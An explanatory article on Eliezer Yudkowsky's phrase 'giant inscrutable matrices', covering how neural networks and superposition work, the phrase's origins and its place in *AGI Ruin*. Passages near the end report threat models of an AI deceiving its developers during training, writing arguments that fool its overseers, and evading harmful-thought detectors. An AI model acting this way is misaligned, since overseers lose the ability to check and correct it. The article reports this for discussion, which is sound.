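# "Giant inscrutable matrices": Eliezer Yudkowsky's phrase for the unreadable numbers inside neural networks

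## What the numbers in a neural network are, and why they are hard to read

"Giant inscrutable matrices" is Eliezer Yudkowsky's phrase for the inside of a modern AI system. Yudkowsky, an American researcher and writer on the dangers of AI, means that the people who build such a system can see every number in it but cannot tell what it is thinking. A fuller wording, "giant inscrutable matrices and tensors of floating-point numbers", appears in *AGI Ruin*, his list of reasons to expect disaster from artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do the full range of human intellectual work. The list comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded, and much of it concerns alignment, the task of making an AI system pursue what its designers intend.

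Apart from "giant" and "inscrutable", the words are ordinary technical terms. A tensor, for instance, is a table of numbers that can have more than two dimensions.

### A network small enough to read

A neural network is a calculation that turns one list of numbers into another. Take one that receives two temperatures, from a kitchen and a hall, and reports how far apart they are. Between its two inputs and its single output sit two intermediate values, which researchers call hidden units or neurons. The network computes each hidden unit by multiplying the temperatures by fixed numbers and adding the results:

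| | Kitchen | Hall |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden unit 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Hidden unit 2 | −1 | 1 |

A rectangular table of numbers like this one is called a matrix, and it turns one list of numbers into another by multiplication and addition. A second matrix, with the single row (1, 1), adds the two hidden units to give the output. The six entries in the two matrices are the network's weights, or parameters. They are set during training and stay fixed while the network is in use.

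With 21 degrees in the kitchen and 18 in the hall, the first hidden unit comes to 3 and the second to −3. Adding them gives 0, which is wrong, and any other pair of temperatures would also give 0. A nonlinear step between the two matrices fixes this. The simplest common one, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0. The hidden units then hold 3 and 0, and the output is 3. If the rooms swap temperatures, the hidden units hold 0 and 3, and the output is again 3.

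The 3s and 0s are activations, numbers a network computes while it processes a particular input. Unlike weights, activations change with every input.

We can explain every part of this network. Hidden unit 1 measures how much warmer the kitchen is than the hall, hidden unit 2 measures how much warmer the hall is, and the output passes on whichever is not zero. The two units and their weights form a circuit, a set of connected parts that carry out an identifiable computation. Interpretability research tries to explain what a network computes by examining its insides, and researchers call it "mechanistic" when they are looking for the actual algorithm, as in this example.

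A person chose these six weights. Larger networks get theirs from gradient descent, a training method that repeatedly changes every weight slightly in the direction that reduces error. Suppose the output weight on hidden unit 1 starts at 0.5 instead of 1, and the kitchen is 2 degrees warmer than the hall. The network outputs 1 when the right answer is 2, so its squared error is 1. The slope of that error with respect to the weight is −4, so raising the weight lowers the error. Gradient descent moves the weight a small distance against the slope, say 0.05 × 4 = 0.2, to 0.7. The output becomes 1.4 and the squared error 0.36. Another step takes the weight to 0.82 and the squared error to about 0.13. Real training adjusts all the weights together, on fresh examples each time. *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, an essay from the online forum LessWrong, describes the starting point of training as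 giant blocks of random numbers, with dimensions like 4096 × 512 × 1024.

A floating-point number is a computer's approximate form of a fractional number, such as 0.0173. As in scientific notation, the computer stores a few leading digits and a separate exponent that sets the position of the point. Berry's *Brain Numbers* describes bfloat16, the 16-bit format behind most large-scale AI training, which Google's Brain team designed in 2017. It has about 65,000 possible values, and the next one after 1.0 is 1.0078125. Its closest value to 0.0173 is roughly 0.01733.

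Networks tolerate this coarseness well, and many use even coarser numbers. At 4 bits, each weight can take only 16 values. Berry cites experiments by Dettmers and Zettlemoyer in which a 60-billion-parameter model at 4 bits outperformed a 30-billion-parameter model at 8 bits that used the same amount of memory, though quality fell sharply below 4 bits. A network limited to 16 values per weight is no easier to follow, so long decimals are not what makes the weights hard to read.

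### How giant

Nearly all of today's large systems are transformers, the network design behind large language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a list of numbers. It then passes these lists through a stack of layers, each with two steps. The attention step calculates how relevant each earlier token is to the current one and combines information from those tokens, weighted by relevance. The feed-forward step processes each token separately, using a matrix, a nonlinear step and another matrix, as in the temperature network but on a larger scale. Both steps add their results to the token's running list, known as the residual stream. After the last layer, the network turns the list into a score for every token that might come next.

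Most companies no longer publish the dimensions of their best models, but OpenAI did so for GPT-3. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, give it 96 layers and a width of 12,288, the width being the length of each token's list. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, supply a rule for turning such dimensions into a number of weights:

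weights ≈ 12 × layers × width²

The 12 comes from counting matrices. Attention uses four square ones, each as wide and as tall as the residual stream. The feed-forward step uses two oblong ones, because it expands the list to four times its width and then shrinks it back, and each of these is as big as four squares. Four and eight make twelve. For GPT-3:

12 × 96 × 12,288² = 173,946,175,488

or about 174 billion. Brown and colleagues report 175.0 billion. The rule leaves out the tables that turn tokens into numbers, along with some small additive terms, and these account for the gap.

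Reading all of GPT-3's weights at one per second, without sleeping, would take a person about 5,500 years. Each of its 192 feed-forward matrices would take 19 years. Stored in a 16-bit format, the weights take up about 350 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard disk.

GPT-3 is now small. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the model card for a model the Chinese company released in July 2026, lists 2.8 trillion weights, sixteen times as many. Reading them at the same pace would take nearly 89,000 years. The total can mislead, though, because the model uses only 104 billion weights to process any one token, fewer than GPT-3 uses. According to the card, Kimi K3 divides most of its feed-forward weights into 896 blocks, or "experts", and selects 16 of them for each token.

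Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, meaning anyone may download its numbers. At its launch, Moonshot called it the world's largest open-weight model, according to NDTV's *China Launches World's Largest Open AI Model To Rival US Tech Giants*. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) still described it that way after the weights came out on 26 July. Other developers have published models in the same range, including one from the French company Mistral that Stanciuc (2026) reported in October in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*.

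### Why seeing every number is not understanding

A neural network is hard to read because its numbers come without names or explanations, not only because there are so many of them. No single person has read all of an operating system's tens of millions of lines of code, but engineers can still find their way around it because the programmers split it into named parts and left notes on what each part does. A programmer who wrote the temperature calculation by hand might call an intermediate value "kitchen_minus_hall", but a network trained by gradient descent has no such names. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) write in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review by 29 researchers, that developers design the training process but in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces.

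An investigator therefore has to work out what each part is for from the numbers, and the numbers give less help than one might expect. Here is another temperature network:

| | Kitchen | Hall | Weight on the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden unit 1 | −4 | 4 | 0.25 |
| Hidden unit 2 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 2 |

With 21 and 18 degrees, hidden unit 1 comes to −12, which ReLU turns into 0. Hidden unit 2 comes to 1.5, so the answer is 1.5 × 2 = 3. With the temperatures swapped, hidden unit 1 comes to 12 and hidden unit 2 becomes 0, so the answer is 12 × 0.25 = 3. This network gives the same answer as the original for every pair of temperatures, though all its weights are different.

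Two changes produced it. The first was to swap the hidden units, along with their weights. This works in any network because the next step adds up the units' contributions, and order doesn't affect a sum. The feed-forward step in one layer of GPT-3 has 49,152 hidden units, and the number of ways to order them has about 209,000 digits. The second change was to multiply a unit's incoming weights by a positive number and divide its outgoing weight by the same number. This works with ReLU because doubling a ReLU's input exactly doubles its output. Many language models use smoother nonlinear steps without this property, so the same rescaling would change their output.

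An investigator who knows about these changes can correct for them fairly easily, by relabelling the units or fixing a common scale. But they rule out the most natural ways of reading a table of weights. A unit's position has no meaning, so unit 17 in one training run has no particular connection with unit 17 in the next. Where rescaling works, the size of a single weight has no meaning either, so the −4 in the second network matters no more than the 0.5 below it.

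When one linear step directly follows another, the numbers passed between them can be changed in far more ways without affecting the output. Suppose one matrix produces the pair (3, 1) and another matrix uses it. An engineer could change the first matrix to produce the sum and difference, (4, 2), and change the second to reverse this, since half of 4 + 2 is 3 and half of 4 − 2 is 1. The output stays the same, but the pair passed between the matrices no longer contains either of the old numbers. The same is possible with any linear mixing that another linear mixing can reverse.

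*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), by Elhage, Hume and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, makes this point about word embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for words. If you apply any invertible transformation M to the embeddings and its inverse M⁻¹ to the weights that follow, you get an identical model with entirely different coordinates. The paper counts the transformer's residual stream among the places where individual coordinates have no special status. So there is no reason to expect the 5,000th of the 12,288 numbers in GPT-3's residual stream to stand for anything.

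A direction, meaning a particular mixture of the coordinates, may stand for something. The classic example also comes from word embeddings. Subtracting the list of numbers for "man" from the list for "king" and adding the list for "woman" gives a result near the list for "queen", which suggests that one direction in the space tracks gender. The result has its critics. Researchers call a property of the input that a network represents internally a feature, and they usually look for features as directions in the activations. The definition is loose. Elhage and colleagues considered three versions and worked with one that they admit is slightly circular, which defines a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron.

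Individual coordinates do matter inside the feed-forward step, because the nonlinear step acts on each hidden unit separately. It therefore makes sense to ask what a single neuron means, and in some networks many neurons have clear meanings. Many in the early layers of InceptionV1, an image classifier, respond to curves or other simple visual shapes. Such neurons seem to be rare in large language models, where researchers usually find "polysemantic" neurons, which respond to several unrelated things. Sharkey and colleagues report the same of attention heads, the parallel units of a transformer's attention step. They conclude that networks do not divide naturally into their architectural components, so explaining them requires different units.

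### Three features in two dimensions

Elhage and colleagues propose that one neuron represents several features because the network stores more features than it has dimensions, which it does by letting their directions overlap. They call this superposition. A small example shows when it works.

A network might have only two numbers in which to store three features, A, B and C. The two numbers are the coordinates of a point in a plane, and each feature has an arrow of length 1, with the arrows 120° apart. A points along (1, 0), B along (−0.5, 0.87) and C along (−0.5, −0.87). To store the features that are present, the network adds up their arrows. To read a feature back, it multiplies the stored point by that feature's arrow, coordinate by coordinate, and adds the products. If only one feature is present, reading it gives 1, and reading either of the others gives −0.5, the cosine of 120°.

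| Features present | Stored point | Read-out for A, B, C | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only A is present, the raw read-out also contains false traces of B and C, but these are negative, so the nonlinear step removes them and A is recovered perfectly. When A and B are present together, each partly cancels the other, so the network recovers both at half strength. When all three are present, they cancel completely, and the output is the same as when none are present.

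Whether the triangle is the better arrangement depends on how often features occur together. Suppose each feature is present with probability p, independently of the others, and score an arrangement by its squared error summed over the three features. The triangle has no error when at most one feature is present, an error of 0.5 when two are present, and an error of 3 when all three are, for an average of 1.5p² + 1.5p³. The alternative is to give A and B a dimension each and leave out C, which is then always estimated as its average value, p. The average error is then p(1 − p). The two averages are equal at p = 1/3. When each feature is present half the time, the triangle's error is more than twice the alternative's (0.56 against 0.25), but when each is present one time in twenty, it is about a twelfth as large (0.004 against 0.048).

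Most things a language model might need to represent are much rarer than one in twenty. For example, Elhage and colleagues point out that few tokens in any body of text refer to Martin Luther King. Spaces with more dimensions also have more room for arrows than a plane does. In a space of 12,288 dimensions, two directions picked at random typically overlap by about 0.009, compared with 0.5 for the triangle's arrows. The number of directions that can stay nearly perpendicular to one another grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

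The triangle also shows where polysemantic neurons could come from. If its two coordinates are two neurons, the first has the value −0.5 whether B or C is present, so it cannot distinguish them by itself, and it also responds to A. The network still holds three clean features, but they do not lie along the axes, where an investigator would look first.

No one told the triangle network what to do with its weights, of course, because it is only a drawing. The question Elhage and colleagues put to the test was whether gradient descent finds such arrangements unprompted. They trained small networks to squeeze a list of artificial features into fewer numbers with a matrix W and then recover it with the same matrix turned on its side:

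x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Here x is the list of features, x′ is the recovered list, and b is a set of adjustable offsets. The experimenters controlled each feature's sparsity, which is the share of the time it is absent, and its importance, which is the penalty for recovering it inaccurately.

In one run, a network had two dimensions for five features of unequal importance. When the features were always present, the network kept the two most important, at right angles, and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity it stored four, in two pairs, with the members of each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. A version of the network without the ReLU kept only as many features as it had dimensions, whatever the sparsity. Without a nonlinear step, nothing removes the −0.5s shown in the table above, and the interference adds more error than storing an extra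 feature removes.

With two features and a single dimension, a network can store either feature alone or store both as opposites. As the experimenters varied the features' sparsity and relative importance, the best option changed abruptly, which Elhage and colleagues liken to a phase change in physics, such as ice melting. In a larger test with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the features formed shapes such as opposite pairs, triangles, pentagons and tetrahedra. The experimenters measured the fraction of a dimension each feature occupied, which is 2/3 in a triangle, where three features share two dimensions, and 1/2 in an opposite pair. Opposite pairs persisted over a wide range of sparsity.

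They also found that a network can compute with features while those features are in superposition. They demonstrated this with circuits that compute the absolute value of a number, much like the temperature network, which computes the absolute value of a difference. If many such circuits share the same neurons, the weights are hard to read directly, because any given weight belongs to several circuits at once and its value is a compromise between the values those circuits require.

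Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks" from these results. They suspected that the tidy geometry was at least partly a peculiarity of their set-up, in which the features were artificial and mostly independent of one another. When they made features correlated, the shapes changed. The model represented features that tended to occur together at right angles where there was room, and features that never occurred together in opposite directions.

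*Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) continues work on the toy model, giving all features equal importance and examining how many a network represents as its width changes. It distinguishes a partial regime, in which directions overlap but the network still leaves out some features, from a full regime, in which it represents every feature. Superposition remains the leading explanation of polysemantic neurons in large models, and the practical case for it rests mostly on how well the methods built to undo it have worked.

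### What the phrase leaves out

"Matrices" is a fair description of the arithmetic, since linear functions make up the vast majority of a network's computation, as Elhage and colleagues observe. But even a giant network would not be inscrutable if it were made only of matrices. Matrices applied one after another, with nothing in between, multiply out into a single matrix, and mathematicians have had standard methods for breaking a matrix into simpler parts for well over a century. For the temperature network without its ReLU, the product is (0, 0), so it is easy to see why the answer was always 0.

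The nonlinear steps prevent this. With ReLU, the temperature network behaves like the matrix (1, −1) when the kitchen is warmer and like (−1, 1) when the hall is. Each hidden unit is either on or off, and each pattern of on and off amounts to a different matrix. Two units allow up to four patterns, and three hundred allow up to 2³⁰⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. An explanation that fits the network's behaviour on one input may therefore fail on the next. For a reader who goes through the weights one at a time, this is a much bigger obstacle than the quantity of numbers.

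The phrase also leaves out that people know the architecture exactly, because they chose it. In a transformer like GPT-3, information passes between tokens only in the attention steps, and only from earlier tokens to later ones. Anyone looking for where the network connects a pronoun with an earlier name can therefore start with those steps and ignore the feed-forward steps at first. An investigator with the weights can also record every activation, change any number and rerun the network as often as needed. Neuroscientists can do nothing close to this with a living brain, a contrast that Sharkey and colleagues also draw.

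The training procedure is also known. Brown and colleagues trained GPT-3 to predict the next token, using 300 billion tokens of text. About 60% came from a filtered crawl of the web, most of the rest from other web pages and books, and 3% from Wikipedia. In general terms, the weights have the values they do because those values improved predictions on that text. *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* attributes most of the difficulty of reading them to the text and little to the matrices. It argues that a model has to represent much of what people write about to predict their writing, so any other kind of system that did this equally well would be about as hard to read at first.

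## Where the phrase came from and how it spread

The earliest example on record of Yudkowsky's phrase dates from early September 2021, when he spent an afternoon answering questions about AGI in an online chat room. The participants came by invitation and were anonymous by default. He may well have used the words before then, in conversation or on Twitter, but no earlier instance has come to light. He had not settled on a wording. In that one conversation he spoke of "giant vectors of floats", "enormous inscrutable floating-point vectors" and "giant inscrutable vectors of floating-point numbers". ("Floats" is programmers' shorthand for floating-point numbers.)

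He told the group that the situation looked incredibly grim to him, partly for recent reasons. In an earlier debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he had argued that AI would gain ability quickly by improving itself. Since then, he said, he had been unpleasantly surprised by how little architectural complexity a system needed before it began to generalise, and by how fast such systems improved with more computing power. He could now imagine people scaling a system up to human level and beyond with no self-improvement at all. Such a network would be very capable but simple in design, and nearly everything it could do would be somewhere in its weights.

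### The 2021 chat

Floating-point numbers first came up when a participant proposed a form of what researchers call scalable oversight: using AI only for tasks whose results people know how to check, with other AIs helping the checkers. Yudkowsky's test case was a machine that designs molecular-scale factories. "You're allowed to look at floating-point numbers and Python code," he wrote, and he asked how anyone would get from there to a design they could trust. The overseers in his scenario have full access to the numbers but still lack the answer they need.

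The participant replied that people could check the arguments for a design without being able to produce either the design or the arguments. Yudkowsky thought a superintelligence could write arguments that fooled its readers, so they would need some reason to trust it before they started reading. The participant then said the plan was to start with the way human engineers would do the work unaided and automate that a piece at a time, rather than to start with a superintelligence. Yudkowsky objected that this would be too slow, because he expected someone else to build an AGI the easy way decades before the careful method produced results.

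Later, someone asked Yudkowsky how he felt about the AI safety community. "Very grim," he answered, and he discussed some of its members by name. He thought Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic and a pioneer of mechanistic interpretability, would get "far too little done far too late". Yudkowsky imagined a day when an AGI that nobody could align already existed. Interpretability researchers would be showing off an "interesting visualized pattern in the attention of the key-value matrices in layer 47", when the question was "okay but was the AGI plotting to kill us or not". The key and value matrices in his joke are real parts of a transformer's attention step.

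In the next sentence, Yudkowsky praised Olah for still trying to do work on a path to something important, "which makes him exceptional in the field". He described most other work on AI safety as a vast desert of the fake, the pointless and the predictable.

Yudkowsky used the word "inscrutable" a moment later, after a participant objected that people solve big problems by solving many small ones. He predicted that they would end up "staring down the gun of a completely inscrutable model", with a pile of papers about small problems but no way to read what went on inside the model. He was describing the model as a whole and didn't mention numbers.

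The participant answered that GPT was not going to kill everyone if someone scaled it up further. Yudkowsky didn't dispute this. He said GPT-3 did not scale in the way he was worried about, so he expected an AGI to look more like MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned to play Go, chess and Atari games without being told the rules. A little later, when he first wrote about inscrutable vectors, he also used MuZero as his example, though people now mostly use "giant inscrutable matrices" to describe language models.

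### The argument with Omohundro

The fullest versions of the phrase came from an argument about mathematical proof. Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, thought that proof was the most powerful tool for constraining intelligent systems. He pointed out that a 500-line Python program can quickly verify the 38,000 theorems in MetaMath, a library of formal mathematics, and that GPT-F, a transformer, could already prove 56% of them. He wanted developers to define limits on an AI's behaviour, prove that the AI's program respects them, and build hardware that runs the program only after checking the proof.

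Yudkowsky could not see how to prove a theorem about anything like MuZero that implied it wasn't trying to harm people. He wrote that when "enormous inscrutable floating-point vectors" are a key component, it would be very hard to find theorems about them that correspond to anything about safety in the outside world.

Omohundro pointed out that guarantees about floating-point calculations already existed. Interval computation provides them by following a range of possible values through the program instead of a single value, and it typically takes about twice as much computation as ordinary calculation. In the small network that compares the temperatures of a kitchen and a hall, suppose the thermometers read 21 and 18 degrees and are accurate to a tenth of a degree. The kitchen is then between 20.9 and 21.1, and the hall between 17.9 and 18.1. The first hidden unit, kitchen minus hall, must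 lie between 2.8 and 3.2. The second must lie between −3.2 and −2.8, so ReLU turns it into 0. The output is therefore guaranteed to be between 2.8 and 3.2.

This guarantee might be useful to an engineer, but it would hold just as well if the kitchen thermometer were hanging in the garden, because nothing in the calculation refers to a kitchen. Yudkowsky was making the same complaint about systems in which nobody knows what most of the numbers refer to. "It wasn't floating-point error that was going to kill you," he told Omohundro. An anonymous participant agreed, saying that existing proofs of this kind covered only the local execution of an algorithm and not what the computation was about.

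Omohundro accepted that a useful proof has to include a model of the world. He said that guaranteeing a robot butler never leaves the house requires formal descriptions of the robot's position, the property's boundaries, the hardware and the program. He didn't think this was especially hard, since engineers already reason about such things informally. His answer works well for a robot's position, which anyone can measure from outside, but less well for Yudkowsky's question of whether a system is trying to hurt people. Omohundro said he was still unsure how to constrain a system's use of language.

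He also expected the problem to go away. He called large networks trained by gradient descent "a very temporary state of affairs", because they waste computation on weights that are irrelevant to a given input. He mentioned the mixture-of-experts design as one remedy, and Kimi K3 uses it five years later. Networks now waste less computation, but they still consist of matrices trained by gradient descent.

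Yudkowsky did not think a tidier kind of machine learning would be enough. Even if some unexpected innovation replaced the vectors with better-organised representations, he wrote, what the network learned would be "uncommented and not well-matched with human compressions of reality". Uncommented code has no explanatory notes. So by 2021 he saw two separate obstacles: the numerical form of what a network learns, and the fact that no person had chosen the concepts in it.

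### From vectors to matrices

*AGI Ruin*, which Yudkowsky published in June 2022, repeats the joke about Olah without naming him. In item 25, the pattern in layer 47 becomes "interesting graphs of where a transformer layer is focusing attention", and the unanswered question becomes "So was it planning how to kill us or not?" The same item has the long form of the phrase, with matrices and tensors in place of vectors. In item 26 he drops the tensors and the floating-point numbers and writes only of "the giant inscrutable matrices". By the end of that item he has turned the description into a name for a type of AI, and contrasts a "medium-strength system of inscrutable matrices" with a high-strength one.

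He also used a new example, GPT-3, in item 33, where he refers to a "giant wall of floating-point numbers" with something alien behind it. The edition now on MIRI's website has a newer introduction but keeps "giant inscrutable matrices" in the list.

The switch from "vectors" to "matrices" slightly changed the technical meaning. A vector is a single list of numbers, which in a neural network usually means activations, while the matrices hold the weights. In the chat, Yudkowsky had used "vectors" for a system's representations of the world, which suggests activations, but also for something a system learns from a dataset, which suggests weights, so he probably wasn't choosing the word carefully. "Matrices" better describes the file that a developer stores or publishes, but it is less accurate for the activations, which interpretability researchers spend most of their time reading. Someone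 could learn a lot about what a network is doing on a particular input without understanding its matrices any better.

### Podcasts, a magazine and a stage

In early 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, Yudkowsky started to reach people who had never heard of alignment. The first big occasion was an interview on the cryptocurrency podcast Bankless. When the hosts asked how worried they should be about ChatGPT, he said "Zero." According to *Full Transcript*, a lightly edited text of the episode, he explained that ChatGPT sometimes failed to predict what a person would say next, in ways that suggested "that capability just is not in the giant inscrutable matrices". Its makers had trained it to predict, so it would be using that capability if it had it.

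He used the phrase there within minutes of starting, without explaining it, to reassure his listeners. He used "inscrutable" in a sense that allowed educated guesses, since he was inferring what the matrices contained from the system's behaviour, without reading any weights. He conceded that this method has limits. People kept finding new prompts that brought out hidden abilities, and an earlier model had sounded smarter when it was first told that it was Eliezer Yudkowsky. But he reasoned that each discovery had revealed only a little more ability, and that taking over the world would require far more.

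Bankless then held a question-and-answer session on Twitter, where co-host Ryan Sean Adams asked about critics who called Yudkowsky's view "doomerism", the latest in a series of false alarms that included nuclear war. Yudkowsky answered that nuclear war was "legible", because everyone knew what would happen if they fired the missiles and nobody stood to profit from starting one. He asked listeners to imagine instead that people could make nuclear weapons out of laundry detergent, and that the weapons produced gold until somebody built one large enough to ignite the atmosphere. Nobody would be able to calculate that size in advance. He said that what happens when "the giant inscrutable matrices go past a certain point of capability" was a factual question, which nobody could settle by psychoanalysing the people who raised it. He called his view a falsifiable hypothesis, but added that everyone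 would be dead if it turned out to be true.

In the same session Yudkowsky brought up Olah again and called his work "unabashedly good". He said Olah "is taking a microscope to these giant inscrutable matrices" to find out what goes on inside. His one reservation about the work was that publishing the results might help other people build more capable systems. The first transcript on LessWrong had two question marks in place of Olah's name in the microscope remark, although the person who posted it had spent more than eight hours correcting an automatic transcription. A commenter supplied the name.

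Yudkowsky's praise in 2023 and his joke in 2021 are compatible, because in both he treats the inside of a network as something people can study but have barely begun to understand. On Lex Fridman's podcast in the spring of 2023, he proposed large prizes for interpretability research, which he would have had no reason to do if he believed the matrices were unreadable in principle. Around the same time, he talked about returning to research, perhaps at Anthropic, Conjecture or Redwood Research, to see whether he could find "anything clever to do with the giant inscrutable matrices".

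His most widely quoted version of the phrase is "giant inscrutable arrays of fractional numbers", which appeared in TIME on 29 March 2023. He was responding to an open letter that called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which he had not signed because he thought it asked for too little. He wrote that surviving the creation of something much smarter than humans was possible in principle, but that it would take careful preparation, new scientific discoveries, and probably a kind of AI not made of such arrays. "Arrays" and "fractional numbers" are plainer terms for matrices or tensors and floating-point numbers.

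Later in the TIME essay, Yudkowsky used inscrutability to argue that people might be wronging an AI without knowing it, rather than that AI might harm people without warning, as he argues elsewhere. He said that none of the danger depended on whether AI systems were conscious, but that he felt a moral duty to mention the question. Nobody knew how to decode anything in "the giant inscrutable arrays", so nobody could tell whether a system was aware of itself. He thought the systems of the day were probably just imitating the talk of self-awareness in their training data. But if GPT-5 improved on GPT-4 as much as GPT-4 had on GPT-3, he did not think anyone could still justify saying "probably".

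In April he gave a six-minute TED talk at a few days' notice. He described modern AI systems as "giant, inscrutable matrices of floating-point numbers" that people nudge towards better performance "until they inexplicably start working" (*A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky*). The nudging is gradient descent. "Inexplicably" is a little strong, because researchers can explain why training reduces the error, even if they struggle to understand the resulting mechanism.

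| Occasion | Audience | Wording | What he was arguing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat room, September 2021 | Invited participants | "giant inscrutable vectors of floating-point numbers" | Proofs about the numbers are not proofs of safety |
| *AGI Ruin*, June 2022 | People interested in alignment | "giant inscrutable matrices and tensors of floating-point numbers" | Interpretability cannot answer the question that matters |
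| Bankless, early 2023 | Cryptocurrency investors | "the giant inscrutable matrices" | ChatGPT is too weak to be dangerous |
| TIME, March 2023 | General readers | "giant inscrutable arrays of fractional numbers" | Survival probably requires a different kind of AI |
| TED, April 2023 | General audience | "giant, inscrutable matrices of floating-point numbers" | Nobody understands how AI systems work |

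"Giant" and "inscrutable" appear in every version. The technical words vary, but they don't consistently get simpler for less expert audiences. The magazine version was simplified, perhaps in editing, but a few weeks later the TED audience heard almost the same wording that had appeared in *AGI Ruin*. "Floating-point" probably meant little to most people in the hall, and it may have worked better for that reason, because someone who doesn't know the term still learns that the inside of an AI is made of something they couldn't read.

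### "Grown, not crafted"

In September 2025, Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers. The title of its second chapter, "Grown, Not Crafted", describes how developers produce the kind of system that Yudkowsky had called "giant inscrutable matrices". He had already combined the two ideas in the TED talk, where he described the matrices and then how developers nudge them.

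The new slogan suits a popular book because readers don't need to know what a matrix is, and most of them have grown a plant or watched one grow. It is also harder to refute. An interpretability researcher who has worked out what part of a network does can fairly object to "inscrutable", but gradient descent still produced that part, and no engineer designed it. The new slogan is somewhat less precise, because "grown" doesn't describe what is inside the system or explain why it is hard to read. It could also suggest that developers have less control than they do over the architecture and the training data.

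Yudkowsky seems to have moved in the same direction in interviews. In *Foyle's Shortform*, a LessWrong post about Yudkowsky's appearance on Chris Williamson's podcast Modern Wisdom, Foyle thought Yudkowsky was "developing better and sharper analogies" and called the interview his best account of the dangers so far. This is one listener's opinion, but it fits with a book that explains AI by comparing it to growing things.

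### How other people have used it

News outlets picked up the version from TIME. Futurism quoted the whole sentence about what survival would require, ending with the "giant inscrutable arrays of fractional numbers". Slashdot's *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut It All Down* ran a short extract from the essay that kept that sentence but cut much of the text around it. Both outlets clearly presented the words as Yudkowsky's, and neither excerpt explains what the arrays are.

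Listeners to his podcast appearances picked up the other version. After the Fridman interview, the Substack newsletter Popular Rationalism summarised his position this way: programs like ChatGPT amount to "giant inscrutable matrices", with the functions that solve problems somewhere inside them. The writer applauded his warnings but disputed that nobody had raised such issues before, citing Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. The episode's official page, Lex Fridman Podcast's *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, lists *AGI Ruin* first among its books and resources.

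People on LessWrong also used the phrase to argue with Yudkowsky. One commenter objected to what they called his repeated claim that AI systems are "inscrutable piles of numbers". They thought he must know this was untrue, because researchers had published so many partial analyses of neural networks. Another replied that they could hardly think of a technology that people had built and understood less. Neither commenter used Yudkowsky's exact words, and "piles" is less accurate than "matrices" because the numbers in a network have a definite arrangement.

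People certainly used the phrase, but how popular it became is much less certain. *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* opens by remarking that it "has become common" on LessWrong to talk of giant inscrutable matrices as a problem with deep learning. The writer knew the forum well, but the essay disagrees with the idea, which gave the writer some interest in presenting it as widespread, and its opening gives no count. The people who posted the Bankless transcript likewise said that the episode had "gotten a lot of traction", but they were describing a long interview that covered much else.

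In nearly all these examples, the writers are quoting Yudkowsky or responding to him, so the examples are better evidence that the phrase became closely associated with him than that it entered general use. A 2025 LessWrong comment comes closest to treating it as ordinary vocabulary. The commenter recalled thinking that, before 2022, Yudkowsky shared the mistaken hopes behind Cyc, a long-running project to write down common-sense knowledge by hand. By 2025, the commenter wrote, he appeared to believe that the threat "absolutely comes from giant inscrutable matrices". The commenter used the phrase without quotation marks or explanation, evidently expecting others on the forum to understand it. The 2022 date is slightly late, since Yudkowsky was already describing AI systems in nearly these words in September 2021.

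## What the phrase does in Yudkowsky's argument

*AGI Ruin* is a list of more than forty numbered items, and "giant inscrutable matrices" belongs to a small group of them about the inside of the network. In MIRI's edition, Yudkowsky makes five separate claims there:

- Nobody can read the network (items 17 and 25).
- What people can read does not tell them whether the system is planning harm (item 25).
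- Catching a harmful plan does not show anyone how to build a system without one (item 26).
- Training a system against a detector also favours harmful thoughts that the detector misses (item 27).
- The contents may be alien even once people can see them (item 33).

The word "inscrutable" covers only the first claim. Item 26 begins "Even if we did know what was going on", and in item 27 Yudkowsky assumes a detector that works at least some of the time. So a researcher who learns to read part of a network has partly answered the first claim, and perhaps the second, but the other three need separate replies.

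Two premises from earlier in the list make this urgent. In item 3, Yudkowsky writes that alignment has to work on the "first critical try", the first time anyone runs a system able to kill everyone, because a failure would leave nobody to learn from it. In item 4, he says the leading developer cannot wait long, because he expects five other groups to have the same destructive capability two years later.

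Yudkowsky thinks people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, and he does not claim that any of the difficulties is impossible to solve. As an example of what the book might contain, he gives ReLU, a very simple function. For decades researchers mostly used a more fragile one called the sigmoid. So in this argument, "inscrutable" means that nobody will learn to read the matrices in time.

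### Why anyone needs to look inside

Gradient descent corrects only errors that show up in a network's outputs. Suppose someone trains the temperature network on readings from a house where the kitchen is always warmer than the hall. Training might produce both hidden units, which would give the right answer for any readings, or only the first unit, kitchen minus hall. Both networks would be right on every training example, so gradient descent would have nothing left to correct. The flaw would show up in the outputs only when the hall was warmer one day and the one-unit network reported a difference of 0. Anyone who had read the weights would have seen before then that a unit was missing.

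In item 17, Yudkowsky worries about a system that behaves well in training because it is deliberately fooling its developers. He writes that developers have no general way to give a network a particular inner property, or to check that it is there, because they can score only what they can observe from outside.

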